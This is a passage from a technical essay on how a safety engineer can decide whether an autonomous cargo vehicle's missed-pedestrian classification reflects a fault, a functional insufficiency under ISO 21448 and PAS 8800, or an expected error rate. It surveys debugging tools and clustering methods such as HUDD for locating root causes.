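The Bayes error also depends on the sensor. If a heat camera could distinguish people from plants in every low blur, the 15 misses would disappear and the Bayes error would fall to 1.5%. The designers may therefore have been able to avoid some errors by buying a different camera, even if nobody could remove those errors with the one they chose.

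Ambiguous images probably explain few of the 31 misses. The engineer looked at those images again and saw a person in each, so they seem to have contained enough information for a human to recognize one. The engineer may have guessed well in some cases, though, or the network may have received a smaller, blurrier copy of the picture. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists two limits on computer vision: imperfect learning, and ambiguity, especially for distant objects and in poor light or weather. An experiment that Buda and colleagues describe shows that a network can fail on an unambiguous image. Researchers changed an image of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a network that normally performed well labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

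Imperfect learning is therefore the more likely reason the network missed the person in the grass. It also means that who gets missed is partly accidental. Buda and colleagues mention the Rashomon effect, in which many models do equally well on a test but give different outputs for individual inputs. Another network with 31 misses might recognise this person and miss somebody else.

#### What "no free lunch" shows

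Buda and colleagues also argue from the "no free lunch" theorem that prediction errors are inevitable. As they state it, all algorithms that learn to classify from labelled examples perform equally well on new inputs when averaged over all possible datasets. They infer that a model that does well on some inputs must do worse on others.

To illustrate the theorem, suppose a classifier labels one new image "person" and another "vegetation". If each image really shows one or the other, there are four possibilities. The classifier gets both images right in one of them, one right in two of them and neither right in the last, so it averages one correct label out of two. Any other classifier has the same average. Without assumptions about which possibilities are more likely, there is no basis for calling one classifier better than another.

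But the images show only one of the four possibilities, and in that one a classifier may get everything right. The theorem compares performance across possible worlds, including worlds in which an object's appearance has nothing to do with what it is. Buda and colleagues draw a conclusion about different inputs in one world, which doesn't follow from the theorem. If people and grass look reliably different on the vehicle's tracks, the theorem does not prevent a network from telling them apart every time. The theorem does show that learning from examples requires some assumption about how new cases resemble old ones, and that no assumption works everywhere. Limited examples and ambiguous images are reason enough to expect mistakes, even without the theorem.

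#### Why an expected rate does not excuse a miss

Expecting some misses does not explain this one. A relay that burns out does so for a reason, such as a badly soldered joint, even if the buyer expected a few to fail. Similarly, a network with a miss rate of 6.3% could have a large gap in its training images, and a developer who answers every miss by saying that no network is perfect will never look for that gap.

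Defenders of this explanation can reply that there *need* be no fault, which engineers should conclude only after looking for mistakes in the data and training. Even if the network has no fault, the vehicle's design may have one. Engineers who know that a component will sometimes be wrong, and give the vehicle no other way of avoiding people, have made an ordinary design error. Salay and colleagues conclude that for the most safety-critical functions, better training data alone are unlikely to reduce the error rate enough. They therefore want the standard to require fault tolerance, for example by using several pedestrian recognisers built from different models and training sets, so that disagreements between them reveal a possible miss.

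A network can also have something wrong with it when its label is right. Buda and colleagues call this an error of justification. Their example is a classifier trained to tell wolves from dogs. Most of the wolves in the training images stood in snow, so the classifier learned to use the background. It could do well in a test while relying on something unrelated to wolves.

The cargo vehicle's network might recognise people partly by the bare ground around their feet. Some of its 460 hits would then be errors of justification, and it would have missed the person in the tall grass because the bare ground was missing. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, the network's reliance on bare ground would be a dormant fault that the grass activated. This would be a much better explanation than that approximations are sometimes wrong, because it predicts whom the network will miss next. But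 the engineer would need evidence that the network uses the ground.

### Calling it a functional insufficiency

Car engineers had a similar problem before they had a settled account of machine learning. ISO 26262 deals with hazards that come from malfunctioning behaviour, but a driver-assistance system can be dangerous even when every part works as designed, for example when its camera cannot see through fog. The companion standard ISO 21448 covers such cases. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes ISO 26262 as covering systematic faults and random hardware faults, and ISO 21448 as adding functional insufficiencies for systems with complex sensors such as cameras.

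ISO 21448 aims at "safety of the intended functionality", which Simkin's (2021) slides on the standards define as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency can be an insufficiency of specification, where the requirements for the vehicle or one of its electrical or electronic parts omit something important. It can also be a performance insufficiency, where a part is not capable enough. Jama Software (2025), which sells requirements management tools, gives the example of a sensor that fails to detect objects in heavy rain.

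An insufficiency does no harm until there is what ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition, a circumstance in a driving situation that sets off a reaction contributing to dangerous behaviour. *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*, from the safety testing and certification company UL Solutions, describes a training set that lacks some kind of animal because nobody specified that it should be included. The triggering condition is the presence of that animal on the road. The model may then miss or misclassify it, and the vehicle may hit it.

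For the cargo vehicle, the triggering condition might be a person kneeling in tall grass ahead. If the requirements never mentioned people in that position, the problem is an insufficiency of specification. If they did, and the network is not good enough at recognising people partly hidden by grass, the problem is a performance insufficiency. An engineer can use either description without identifying a wrong weight or a careless developer.

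#### How the newer documents classify a miss

Annex D of ISO 21448 discusses machine learning, but ISO has since published a fuller treatment, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). It adapts ISO 26262 to handle the risks of malfunctioning AI and extends ISO 21448 to handle the risks of functional insufficiencies. It also proposes a causal model of how these insufficiencies arise. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), a survey of standards for automated driving, finds that PAS 8800 gives the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, but that the standards together still do not fully cover the limitations of deep networks.

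Under this scheme, the case of the person in the grass would normally count as a functional insufficiency, because the vehicle's hardware and code worked as intended. BSI, the British standards body, makes the same distinction in a worked example about a machine-learning component that identifies traffic signs. It separates the component's own insufficiencies from random hardware failures and from systematic faults in the platform that runs it.

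Insufficiencies and faults are harder to tell apart by their causes. ISO's abstract for PAS 8800 mentions "output insufficiencies" separately from systematic errors. Jama Software's slides, however, explain a functional insufficiency in PAS 8800 as a "systematic safety-related error" of an AI component, and attribute it to a problem with the data or the design, which is largely where Salay and colleagues look for faults. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) likewise observes that PAS 8800 moves the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and tools. Someone who blames the training set and someone who speaks of a functional insufficiency may therefore be describing the same gap in the training images.

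TR 5469, which is not limited to cars, does less to settle the matter. It takes its definition of systematic failure from IEC 61508. Missing the kneeling person fits that definition fairly well, since the miss recurs until somebody changes the network or the vehicle. But the report's list of 17 definitions does not include "fault". The report classifies AI technologies by how far engineers can use existing safety standards to show that a technology is safe. In Class I, the existing standards are enough. Where engineers cannot show compliance directly, the report describes a three-stage approach with acceptance criteria for each stage. Neither the classes nor this approach determines whether a single wrong label is a fault.

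The report is also guidance, not mandatory requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out. Its planned successor is a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The comment period for a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards catalogue.

#### Whether the new name adds anything

A sceptic could call "functional insufficiency" a polite name for a fault. That is nearly right under the broad definition of Avižienis and colleagues, by which a vehicle has a fault if its requirements omit kneeling people. The term could also do harm if developers used it to record a preventable mistake as a natural limit of the technology.

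ISO 21448 adds the triggering condition. A tester can stage the situation described by "the network tends to miss people kneeling in tall grass", whereas "the weights are faulty" gives them nothing to test. If the network recognises 19 out of 20 people in that position, the engineer has probably identified the wrong condition. The standard also treats the risk as a safety problem whether or not anyone can show that something broke, which removes a possible excuse for inaction.

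Judging performance insufficient still requires a target. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance requirements for the AI component. It argues that this assumption does not hold for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions and hand control back to a driver. The cargo vehicle's network meets the requirement to recognise 90% of people, so its performance is sufficient by that measure. If the remaining misses make the vehicle too dangerous, the insufficiency is in the 90% requirement or in the decision to rely on the network without a separate safeguard.

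The status of a miss can also change over time. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), PAS 8800 recommends that developers derive safety requirements partly from functional insufficiencies they discover during operation. Suppose the cargo vehicle's developers respond to the 31 misses by requiring the next network to recognise people kneeling in tall grass, and by specifying training images to match. If they then leave those images out, a wrong label that was an insufficiency in the first version will be the result of an ordinary fault in the second, because the developers departed from their own specification.

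ISO 21448 and PAS 8800 are standards for road vehicles, and neither binds developers working on a military cargo vehicle under MIL-STD-882E. The engineer can still use terms from the two standards if those terms are explained in the safety records.

### One missed person

Applied to the person kneeling in the grass, the four explanations give these verdicts:

| Explanation | What it says about this person | Is there a fault? | What would support it |
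|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are faulty | The stored weights gave "vegetation" the higher score | Yes, if any adjudged cause counts | The same weights miss the person on other hardware |
| The fault is in how people built the network | Somebody got the data, the layers or the training wrong, perhaps by including too few kneeling people | Yes | The training set or training program departs from a requirement, or the requirement left out something foreseeable |
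| There need be no fault | The network learned an imperfect rule, and this person is one of those it gets wrong | Not necessarily in the network, though perhaps in a vehicle that relies on it alone | A careful search of the code, data and training finds no mistake |
| The miss reveals a functional insufficiency | The network is poor at recognising people whom grass partly hides, or the requirements overlooked them, and kneeling in tall grass is the triggering condition | Yes in the broad sense of Avižienis and colleagues, but not if a fault must be a deviation from correct code | The network misses other people when testers stage the same condition |

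## Ruling out ordinary defects in code, data and training

Before concluding that the network simply makes some mistakes, the engineer has to look for problems that any programmer would call defects. Many give no warning. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) distinguishes crash bugs, which visibly disrupt a program, from silent bugs, which let it finish and return wrong results. No universal test can catch every silent bug, because the correct result depends on the function, the data and the context. The engineer therefore has to check each place where one could occur.

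### The order of the checks

| Check | What the engineer does | What a discrepancy would show |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Runs the same image through the same network several times | The label depends on chance or on damaged hardware |
| Input path | Compares the numbers that reach the network with those the training program would produce from the same picture | Something between the camera and the network alters the picture |
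| Deployed version and numerical format | Compares the scores in the vehicle with those on the developers' computers | The vehicle has the wrong weights, or converting the network changed its results |
| Training program | Reviews the code and trains again with any mistake corrected | The program did not carry out the training that the developers designed |
| Settings | Compares the step size, number of layers and so on with the intended values, and tries others | Somebody entered a wrong value or chose a poor one |
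| Training data | Compares the images and labels with the data requirements | The network learned from wrong or missing examples |

Checks of the output, the input path and the deployed version come first because they leave the trained weights unchanged. They take little computation and can identify the cause of a single misclassification. If correcting the input changes the label, the input was responsible. Checking the training program, the settings or the data usually means retraining the network, which takes a lot of computation and changes all the weights, so it can alter the labels of images that the defect never affected.

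Repeating a run can reveal a defect. *torchtest2* (2026), which describes a tool for testing networks built with the PyTorch framework, gives the example of a component that left dropout switched on after training. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. If it stays on afterwards, the same picture can get different labels on different runs. The cargo vehicle's network labels each of the 31 missed people the same way on every run, which makes this kind of defect unlikely.

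The deployed version needs its own check because developers often convert a network before installing it. A compiler translates it into fast code for a particular processor, and the conversion may round its weights to fewer digits. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes such compilers as critical but little studied, and *Ekka* (2026) presents a tool for diagnosing silent errors in trained language models. Rounding alone is unlikely to explain why the network missed the person kneeling in the grass, whose two scores were 0.85 apart. A shift of 0.01 in each score could reverse the order of 1.500 and 1.495, but it could not close a gap that large. The vehicle's scores in this example also match those on the developers' computers.

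### Six misses from one camera

The input path does contain a defect. Some of the test pictures are thermal frames, which record heat and which the vehicle uses at night. Each thermal camera reports heat as a whole number from 0 to 16,383. Its software should divide by 16,383 to give the network values between 0 and 1, but one camera's software divides by 65,535, the maximum for a different type of sensor. A warm person with a reading of 12,000 should reach the network as

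12,000 / 16,383 ≈ 0.73,

but arrives as

12,000 / 65,535 ≈ 0.18.

These frames are about a quarter as bright as they should be. Neither the labellers nor the engineer noticed, because their image viewer brightens dark pictures automatically. The network doesn't brighten them, and its training images came from cameras that scaled their frames correctly.

The engineer corrects the divisor and runs all of that camera's frames again, including those the network had labelled correctly. Six of the 31 misses become hits, and no hit becomes a miss. That leaves

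25 / 491 ≈ 0.051, or 5.1%.

The wrong divisor is a fault even under the narrow definition because a correct version of the code exists and differs in only one place, as with the lift controller's missing equals sign. The engineer also knows which six misses the fault caused, because nothing else changed between the two runs.

Defects like this are easy to overlook if engineers examine only the network. *torchtest2* classifies 21 of 27 silent bugs from two collections as undetectable by a tool that tests the model alone. These include bugs in the training and data-preparation code. Scaling mistakes also occur in specialist software. *TTrace* (2025) lists wrongly scaled inputs among the silent bugs in two libraries for training networks on many processors at once. Its checking tool detected all 11 known bugs that its developers reproduced, and it found three new ones, which the chipmaker NVIDIA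 confirmed.

### The faults that developers report

Knowing what usually goes wrong helps in checking the training itself. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, analysed 1,059 discussions, bug reports and code changes from Stack Overflow and the code-sharing site GitHub. Only 149 of these described faults specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners supplied another 226 reports, bringing the total to 375, which covered 92 kinds of fault.

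They sorted the faults into five main classes. The largest, training, covers faults in the settings, the loss function, the optimiser, the testing procedure and the training data. The model class covers faults in the network's structure, such as a missing layer. "Tensors and inputs" covers arrays of numbers with the wrong shape, type or format. The other two classes cover mistakes in using graphics processors and in calling the framework's functions.

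Arrays of the wrong shape came up 21 times in the online material and five times in the interviews, while too little training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never online. This is probably because a wrongly shaped array often stops the program and sends the programmer to a forum for help, while a forum can do little about a shortage of data. The counts reflect what people discuss, so an engineer can use the taxonomy as a checklist but not to estimate how likely each fault is.

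The checklist is fairly complete. In a survey of 21 other developers, at least half had encountered 13 of the 15 categories they were asked about. Some of the faults are hard to notice. One interviewee had loaded data with the colour channels in the wrong position, and did not understand how the program had run at all.

### A planted bug that accuracy did not reveal

A network can reach high accuracy even when the program that trained it has a bug. *Distortion and Faults in Machine Learning Software* (Nakajima, 2019) compared two programs that train a small network to read handwritten digits. One was probably correct, and the other was a copy with a bug planted in it. Both used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The loss fell in much the same way for both programs, and their accuracy curves were indistinguishable, both rising above 95%.

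Nakajima then used each trained network to distort the training images. For each image, the method searches for a new version that minimises

loss for the correct label + λ × distance from the original image,

where λ sets how heavily to penalise large changes. The new image suits the network better but still resembles the original digit. Nakajima trained each program again on its own distorted images and tested the results on the ordinary test images. Accuracy fell by about 0.1 with the correct program and by about 0.4 with the faulty one.

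So the bug had affected the weights, although the usual accuracy test did not show it. Accuracy is an average over images much like the training images, and two networks can have the same average while behaving differently on other images. This was one bug in one small network, and Nakajima had a correct program to compare it with, which the vehicle's developers lack. But one example is enough to show that good accuracy does not prove the code is sound. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) also found this with real faults in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*. In two of their 86 cases, the faulty and corrected versions both reached perfect accuracy, and the fault showed mainly in the loss.

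Conversely, a bug in the training program may have nothing to do with the 25 remaining misses. Suppose the engineer finds one, corrects it, trains again and gets 20 misses. The old program might also have produced 20 misses if it had started from different random weights. A fairer test is to train both versions several times and compare how often each version's networks miss a particular person. If the old program's networks miss the kneeling person in all five runs and the corrected program's networks miss them in none, the bug is probably the cause. If the counts are four and three, the engineer has learned very little.

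### How well tools find defects

Researchers have built tools to search training programs for faults. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) compared four of these tools with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, on 22 faulty programs. Thirteen contained a single planted fault, such as a wrong loss or step size. The other nine came from Stack Overflow questions and had between one and five faults each.

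The main score was recall, the share of the true faults that a tool named. The researchers calculated it once against the known repair for each program and again after allowing other repairs that worked equally well:

| Tool | How it looks for faults | Recall, known repair only | Recall, any accepted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | Learns to recognise faults from measurements made during training | 0.31 | 0.61 |
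| Neuralint | Checks the program against 23 rules without running it | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | Combines rules about the program with checks during training | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | Matches symptoms during training to likely causes | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | Reads the program and a short description of its task | 0.84 | 0.91 |

GPT-4 did best by a wide margin, but only 46% of the faults it named were real, even when any accepted repair counted. It may also have seen the Stack Overflow questions and their answers during training, which could have inflated its scores. But today's language models are much more capable, so these scores probably understate what an engineer could get from one now.

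#### Several repairs for one fault

Kim and colleagues found the additional repairs through neutrality analysis. The search changes one setting of a program at a time and trains each new version ten times. If a version's average accuracy is at least as good as that of the version it came from, the search can continue from it, keeping the five best versions at each step. Any version that also does at least as well as the known repair counts as an alternative repair. With a limit of 48 hours per program, the search found alternatives for 18 of the 22 programs. It found an average of 69 alternatives for a planted fault and 28 for a real one, and 291 for one digit classifier.

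For example, a program might take very small steps and stop after five passes through the images, before the network has learned much. Either a larger step size or 50 passes would fix the problem, so it is unclear whether the fault was the step size or the number of passes.

On the narrow definition, the answer depends on which correct program we compare this one with. The same difficulty arises when we blame the weights, but it is milder here because there are far fewer settings than weights and people chose them. A record of past changes can sometimes resolve it. If a colleague changed the step size by accident last week, most engineers would call that change the fault, even if more passes would also compensate for it. Without such a record, the engineer can say only that the combination of settings was bad.

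A successful repair is therefore weak evidence about what was wrong. In a separate test with 30 faulty programs, GPT-4 significantly improved 28, compared with 17 for a random search of settings and 10 for AutoTrainer, a dedicated repair tool. But GPT-4 brought all seven faulty versions of one news classifier to the same average accuracy of 0.81, whichever fault they contained. The researchers had not identified the faults in the prompt, and in an earlier trial, identifying the faulty settings had made little difference. GPT-4 probably replaced the existing settings with values that work well for that kind of network, which can improve a network without showing a safety engineer what caused a miss.

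#### Planted faults and real ones

These results are hard to apply to the cargo vehicle. The known repairs in the benchmark raised every classifier's accuracy by at least seven percentage points, while the wrong divisor lowered the accuracy of the vehicle's network by only 1.2 points. Kim and colleagues also left out faults in the training data, as did *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Jahan, Shah and colleagues, 2025). Its tool, DEFault, was trained on 14,652 programs made by altering 60 real ones. It recognised 94% of 52 real faulty programs as faulty, but assigned their faults to the right category only 63% of the time, compared with about 92% on altered programs held out from training.

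One possible reason for the drop from 92% to 63% is that planted faults do not closely resemble real ones. Ahmed and colleagues measured the resemblance for 86 real faults, 19 in data and 67 in training programs. They trained each version five times. For every test image, they calculated the share of runs in which the correct program's network got the label right and the faulty program's network got it wrong. With *p* for this share under a planted fault and *r* for the share under the real one, they defined

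coupling = Σ min(*p*, *r*) / Σ *p*

similarity = Σ min(*p*, *r*) / Σ max(*p*, *r*),

where each sum runs over all the test images. Coupling is high if the images that expose the planted fault also expose the real one. Similarity is high only if the reverse is true as well. Take three images with *p* = 1.0, 0.4 and 0 and *r* = 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The smaller values add up to 1.0, so the coupling is 1.0 / 1.4 ≈ 0.71 and the similarity is 1.0 / 2.2 ≈ 0.45. The planted fault gives no hint of the trouble with the third image.

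Faults planted in the code, settings or data before training resembled real faults more than changes made to the weights afterwards did. The faults planted before training had the higher median similarity for 64 of the 86 real faults. This fits the taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues, in which none of the 92 kinds of fault is a change to the weights after training. But even the most realistic types of planted fault had a median similarity of only about 0.25, and the planted faults resembled data faults least. A tool that reliably finds planted faults may therefore miss many real ones.

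Researchers keep using planted faults because real ones are hard to reproduce. Kim and colleagues started with 58 real faulty programs and could use only nine. Nguyen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems*, compared published debugging methods with the faults in the taxonomy and concluded that research had not addressed 52.6% of the issues from GitHub or 70.3% of the problems from the interviews. If a tool finds nothing wrong with the vehicle's training program, that should reassure the engineer only slightly.

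### Whether a suboptimal setting is a defect

Humbatova and colleagues count "suboptimal" settings and network structures as faults. One of their interviewees found that changing the step size by a factor of 10 or 100 altered accuracy by up to 10 to 15%. Another had assumed that a network needed at least four layers in each of its two parts, and later got better results with half as many.

Some settings are so bad that they clearly count as faults. In the benchmark of Kim and colleagues, removing one function from a digit classifier reduced its accuracy from 99% to 10%, which is what guessing among ten digits would achieve. But a setting is suboptimal whenever a better one exists, and a better one almost always does. Nobody knows the best possible settings for a large network. Neutrality analysis found settings that did slightly better than the accepted repairs, so by this standard the repaired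 programs would be faulty too. If every suboptimal setting counted as a fault, blaming one would explain as little about a particular misclassification as blaming the weights.

A requirement is a better standard than an unknown optimum. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) defines a machine-learning bug as a difference between the existing and the required behaviour of a learned component. This definition describes the symptom but leaves the cause open. It also can't be the only test, because the cargo vehicle's network met its 90% requirement even with the wrong divisor.

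The engineer can also ask what the developers meant to do. If they chose a step size of 0.001 and someone typed 0.01, the typing mistake is a fault even if the network passes its test. If their procedure required them to compare several step sizes and they tried only one, that is a fault in the development work. If they compared five values, chose the best and wrote down why, they made no mistake, even if someone later finds a sixth value that would have avoided two misses. The engineer should still record the sixth value, because the developers can use it to make the network safer.

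### Defects in the training data

Training data are the last thing to check because checking them takes the most work, even though they often cause problems. In the survey by Humbatova and colleagues, 95% of developers had encountered problems with training data, more than for any other category. Of those developers, 61% called the problems critical and 78% said fixing them took a lot of effort. Nguyen and colleagues point out that people can introduce mistakes when they collect, clean or label the data, and that these mistakes can affect every later stage of development.

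The effect of a labelling mistake depends on its direction. If the people who wrongly labelled nine of the 500 test images also labelled 10,000 training images as "person" and made mistakes at the same rate, about 180 of those images would show no person. Training on them would make the network more likely to classify grass as a person, which should cause needless stops rather than misses. Images of people labelled "vegetation" would make the network more likely to miss people, so the engineer should start by searching the "vegetation" images for people.

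Missing images are harder to find than wrong labels because the engineer can't inspect them. Grouping the misses by what they have in common can suggest which images are missing. If the engineer suspects a shortage of kneeling people, they can test this by adding 500 pictures of them and training several times, then doing the same with 500 pictures of standing people instead, since more pictures of any kind might help. If only the kneeling pictures reduce the misses of kneeling people, the shortage probably contributed to those misses. Whether the shortage was also a defect depends on whether the developers should have foreseen the need for those pictures.

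In the example, the engineer finds no mistake in the training program, no setting that differs from what the developers intended and no breach of the written data requirements. The engineer therefore can't attribute the 25 remaining misses to any known ordinary defect. Such checks can overlook a lot, though, so an undiscovered defect may still have caused some of the misses.

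## Looking for a cause inside the trained network

The 25 remaining misses are few enough for the engineer to sort by eye. Fifteen show people lying on the ground partly covered by snow, which none of the training images show. Six show people in the distance. The labellers saw these people in full-size photographs, but the network receives smaller copies in which each person is only a few pixels wide. Labellers cannot recognise anyone in these copies either. The last four misses, including the person kneeling in tall grass, have nothing visible in common.

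Researchers have looked for the causes of misclassifications by grouping images, scoring neurons and changing features inside the network. The groups of images suggest explanations but don't prove them. Comparing these methods requires a standard for what counts as finding a cause.

### A test for a located cause

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) defines a root cause as a source of a defect whose removal decreases or removes the defect, a definition taken from the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765. For a trained network, "decreases" is too weak a condition, because further training on almost any pictures of people may reduce the misses a little. A crude change can also end misses without locating their cause. Adding 1.0 to every "person" score would correct the kneeling person's label, but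 the vehicle would then stop for many more bushes.

A stricter test is whether removing the proposed cause ends these failures and leaves other behaviour unchanged. The wrong divisor in the thermal camera's software passes this test, because correcting it turned six misses into hits without turning any hit into a miss.

A change can compensate for a cause without removing it. The wrong divisor made the frames about a quarter as bright as they should have been, so the developers could have ended the six misses by multiplying the weights in the network's first layer by four, even though the weights were not at fault. That change would have failed the second half of the test, because it would have disrupted how the network processed pictures from every other camera. On a vehicle with only that one camera, correcting the divisor and multiplying the weights would both pass, and the engineer would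 have to ask which part departed from its design.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, tried to locate and remove faults that they had planted in vision networks. For example, they rotated the images on their way to the network or flipped some of its weights. They gave the network to an agent built on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's language model, and in most rounds did not tell it whether anything was wrong. The agent could read the weights and run the network a limited number of times before naming a fault and editing the weights. Li and colleagues measured

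recovery = (score after edit − score with fault) / (score without fault − score with fault)

and counted a recovery of at least 0.8 as a repair. If a fault lowers accuracy from 80% to 60% and the edit raises it to 78%, the recovery is 18 / 20 = 0.9.

The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty networks and edited none of the 21 sound ones. It made a successful repair after 115 of 124 correct diagnoses and after none of 13 wrong ones. An internal fault can therefore have a definite location, and repairing the network can depend on finding it. But these networks had a correct version to return to, and the cargo vehicle's network does not. When the researchers shuffled the inputs to a layer, the agent could identify the affected layer but could not reliably restore the original order, so failing to remove a cause doesn't prove that the engineer has looked in the wrong place.

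### Grouping misses by what happened in the network

Fahmy and colleagues' method, HUDD, looks for the causes of misclassifications in networks that nobody has deliberately damaged. It assumes that misclassifications with the same cause involve the same neurons in similar ways.

HUDD first calculates how relevant each neuron was to the wrong output. It takes the score of the label that the network chose and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each neuron contributed. In a simple layer, a neuron's contribution is its activation, the number it passes on, multiplied by the weight of the connection, counting only positive weights. Suppose that two neurons contributed 1.2 and 0.4 to the "vegetation" score of 2.05. Their relevance is

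2.05 × 1.2 / 1.6 ≈ 1.54 and 2.05 × 0.4 / 1.6 ≈ 0.51.

Each amount is then divided among the neurons in the previous layer. The resulting table of numbers for a layer is called a heatmap. A heatmap for one layer of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, has 169 × 256 = 43,264 entries.

HUDD rescales the heatmaps and calculates the distance between every pair of misclassified images *a* and *b*:

distance = √(Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)²),

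where the sum runs over all the neurons in the layer. With only two neurons, heatmaps of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.1) are 0.1 apart, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are about 1.13 apart.

The program then groups the images by hierarchical clustering. Each image starts as its own cluster, and the program repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters. It chooses the number of clusters beyond which adding more would make the clusters only slightly tighter. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.

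Engineers look at a few images from each of these root-cause clusters and decide what the images have in common. Developers then collect new images, and HUDD selects those whose heatmaps are closest to the clusters. People need to label only these. HUDD duplicates images from the smaller clusters until every cluster has equal weight. The developers then retrain the network on the original training set and the selected images, starting from the existing weights.

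Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks. They compared it with two simpler methods that used the same number of newly labelled images but drew them at random:

| Task | Misclassified test images | Clusters | Accuracy before | Accuracy with HUDD | Accuracy with the better random method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of gaze | 5,371 | 16 | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
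| Head position | 1,580 | 17 | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Glasses or no glasses | 838 | 14 | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |

HUDD saves engineers work, since looking at five images per cluster means inspecting between 1.5% and 23% of the misclassified images. The clusters also tend to make sense. For three networks tested on simulated pictures, Fahmy and colleagues listed simulator settings likely to cause errors, such as a gaze angle close to the boundary between two labels. Such a setting characterised 87% of the clusters for gaze, 57% for closed eyes and 88% for head position. The two remaining head-position clusters showed people with visible teeth, which did not appear in the training images.

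In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues checked this more directly by creating failures with known causes, such as poor lighting or a misconfigured camera. They compared 99 combinations of techniques for describing and grouping images. With the best combinations, an average of 94.3% of the images in a cluster had the same cause, and the clusters covered 96.7% of the causes. These combinations also worked for causes behind less than 10% of the failures. On the cargo vehicle, such a method might have grouped the six dark thermal frames and helped the engineer find the incorrect divisor sooner.

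HUDD does less well on the removal test. Retraining cut the glasses network's misclassifications by about 81%, but the gaze network's by only about 7%. Selecting images at random achieved most of this improvement in five of the six networks, so much of the benefit came from having more images, whether or not anyone had identified a cause. Total accuracy also doesn't show whether retraining eliminated the errors in a particular cluster, or how many new errors it introduced.

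### Counting clusters as faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, go further and use the number of clusters to estimate the number of faults. They reason, sensibly, that a tester of ordinary software wants to find many different faults, and a hundred failures caused by one wrong line reveal only one fault. By the same reasoning, the cargo vehicle's 15 misses in the snow may be one problem.

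Their method uses an existing image network, VGG16, to describe each misclassified image with 512 numbers, and adds the correct label and the network's wrong one. It then compresses these descriptions and searches them for dense clusters. For each of six combinations of network and dataset, it found between 85 and 187 clusters. It sorted all but a few of one digit classifier's 9,270 misclassified training and test images into 85 clusters.

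Aghababaeyan and colleagues also tested whether the images in a cluster fail for the same reason. They took the ten largest clusters for each of two networks. For each cluster, they retrained the network on the original training set plus 85% of the cluster's images, then tested it on the remaining 15%. They repeated this five times per cluster. The original networks had misclassified every image in the clusters.

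| Network | Accuracy on held-out images from the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

The first column supports the method, because training on some images in a cluster helped the network classify others it had not seen. But the retrained network still misclassified about a third of the held-out images.

The second column is harder to interpret. Accuracy on the other clusters was between 27% and 31%, whichever cluster Aghababaeyan and colleagues added. They suggest that fixing one fault may partly fix related ones, but then some clusters should have helped the others much more than the rest did. A simpler explanation is that any retraining changes which images a network misses, and so corrects some of the original misses by chance. Retraining without adding any cluster would test this. If it also corrected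 about 28% of the images, the effect of adding the right cluster would be nearer to 39 percentage points than to 67.

The clusters may still be useful for comparing test methods. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, rely on them to evaluate a tool that chooses which unlabelled images people should label and test first. They count 319 faults in a network trained on CIFAR-10, 690 in one trained on the 100-category CIFAR-100, and 5,801 in one trained on ImageNet. With *b* for the number of images chosen, they define

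fault detection rate = clusters represented among the chosen images / min(*b*, total clusters).

Choosing 1% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images gives *b* = 100. CAFD scored 0.75, so its 100 images represented 75 clusters, while the best competing method scored 0.68. CAFD finds a more varied set of misclassifications for the same labelling effort, but this does not show that the network contains 319 separate things to repair.

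The number of clusters also depends on choices such as how many images a cluster must contain. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried several settings, kept those that gave the best-separated clusters, and then discarded the images that belonged to no cluster. Such a procedure might count two faults for the cargo vehicle, one for snow and one for distance, and leave out the other four misses, including the person kneeling in the grass. Leaving them out may be acceptable when comparing test methods, but a safety engineer can't ignore a missed person just because no other miss looks similar.

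### A fault or the conditions of failure

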